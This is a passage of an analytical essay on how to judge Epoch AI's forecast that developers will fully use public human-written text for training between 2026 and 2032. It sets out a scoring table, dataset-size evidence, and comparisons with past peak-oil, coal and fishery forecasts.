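In 2024, the year its 2022 forecast fell due, Epoch AI moved its central date from 2024 to 2028. It explained the change openly, so the revision was an honest correction, but the 2022 forecast should still count as a miss.

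### How to score 2026 to 2032

Epoch AI gives an 80% chance that developers will fully use the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Anyone scoring this forecast has to keep the stock fixed at the central estimate of 300 trillion effective tokens, because a later revision could make a wrong forecast count as correct.

| What happens by the end of 2032 | How to count it |
|---|---|
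| A developer trains on about 100 trillion tokens of public human text, several times over | The forecast was right |
| Computing power keeps growing, and developers leave good public text unused because other data works better | Wrong about use, though right about remedies |
| Computing power keeps growing, and developers find far more good public text than the estimate allows | Wrong, for the same reason as the 2022 forecast |
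| A war or a shortage of chips stops the growth of training runs | The condition failed, so the forecast is largely untested |

At the end of 2026, the public evidence doesn't settle the question. The largest training set a developer has clearly disclosed, Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, is 12% of the central estimate of 300 trillion. Datasets would have to grow by about 32% a year from that size to reach the estimate by the end of 2032, or by a little under 50% a year if the stock grows by 10% a year. Both rates are far below the 2.4-fold annual growth of earlier years, but disclosed datasets have not been growing.

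Smaller observations would help us judge the forecast before then. It would seem more likely to be right if developers loosened their filters, trained on the same pages more times and paid much more for archives. Training much larger models while leaving good public pages unused would be evidence against it.

A company that publishes a total, such as 30 trillion training tokens, seldom says how many were repeated, written by a model, or licensed from private archives. Most of the companies with the largest training runs publish no total. Nobody outside the companies can check Elon Musk's remark that AI has already used up all human-produced data, so it can't settle whether the data has run out.

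Estimating the amount of text from computing power doesn't solve the problem. If C is the compute and r is the number of tokens per parameter, then

D = √(Cr/6)

For a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the two ways of counting parameters give estimates of D that differ by a factor of almost six, so an outsider who knew the exact compute of a secret training run could still confuse 50 trillion tokens with nearly 300 trillion.

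Peak-oil forecasts were also hard to check because, as Brandt complains, forecasters relied on expensive private databases. Lynch found that production followed a bell curve in only 8 of 51 non-OPEC countries in Campbell's book. Campbell would surely have disagreed, and readers without the data couldn't tell who was right. Epoch AI publishes its forecasting method, but the AI developers whose data use it forecasts keep their results private.

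Even a clear miss would be limited evidence against a forecast, because an 80% interval should miss one time in five. If the 20% outside Epoch AI's interval is split evenly between the two ends, the forecast implies a 10% chance that developers will still have unused text after 2032. A sceptic might say 60%. If developers did still have unused text then, an observer's odds should become six times as favourable to the sceptic. That is a real shift, but it would not refute everything the forecasters said.

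### What to expect before looking at the details

The record of failed resource forecasts has different implications for the claims that public text will be fully used, that pretraining will slow, and that AI progress will stop.

Taken alone, the record of failed forecasts makes full use of the text supply look unlikely. People rarely use up a material completely. They left most of Britain's coal underground because the rest cost too much or customers wanted something else. Cost matters less for text that developers can simply copy, but demand may still shift to something else, and forecasts of dates have done badly even when the direction was right. It seems reasonable to put the chance of full use by 2032 well below Epoch AI's 80%, perhaps near 50%, mostly because of the stall in disclosed datasets rather than the history of oil.

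Use of a physical input has never kept growing exponentially for long, whether it was British coal at 3.5% a year or world oil at 7%. This record strongly supports a slowdown in the growth of training text, and the amount used in a training run will almost certainly stop multiplying. Old forecasts are little help in predicting whether models will then gain less from pretraining, because AI developers can enlarge the model and train it on the same text repeatedly. Experiments on those methods deserve much more weight than any base rate.

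The idea that progress will stop has the least support. Britain grew richer for a century after its coal peak. Newfoundland fared worse because it had no good replacement for cod ready. Crews turned to snow crab and lobster, but the province lost a tenth of its population in ten years, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia. AI developers are better placed than those crews because they already train on synthetic data and checked answers. Neither Sutskever nor Epoch AI predicted that progress would stop, so the failures of peak oil forecasts don't count against them on that point.
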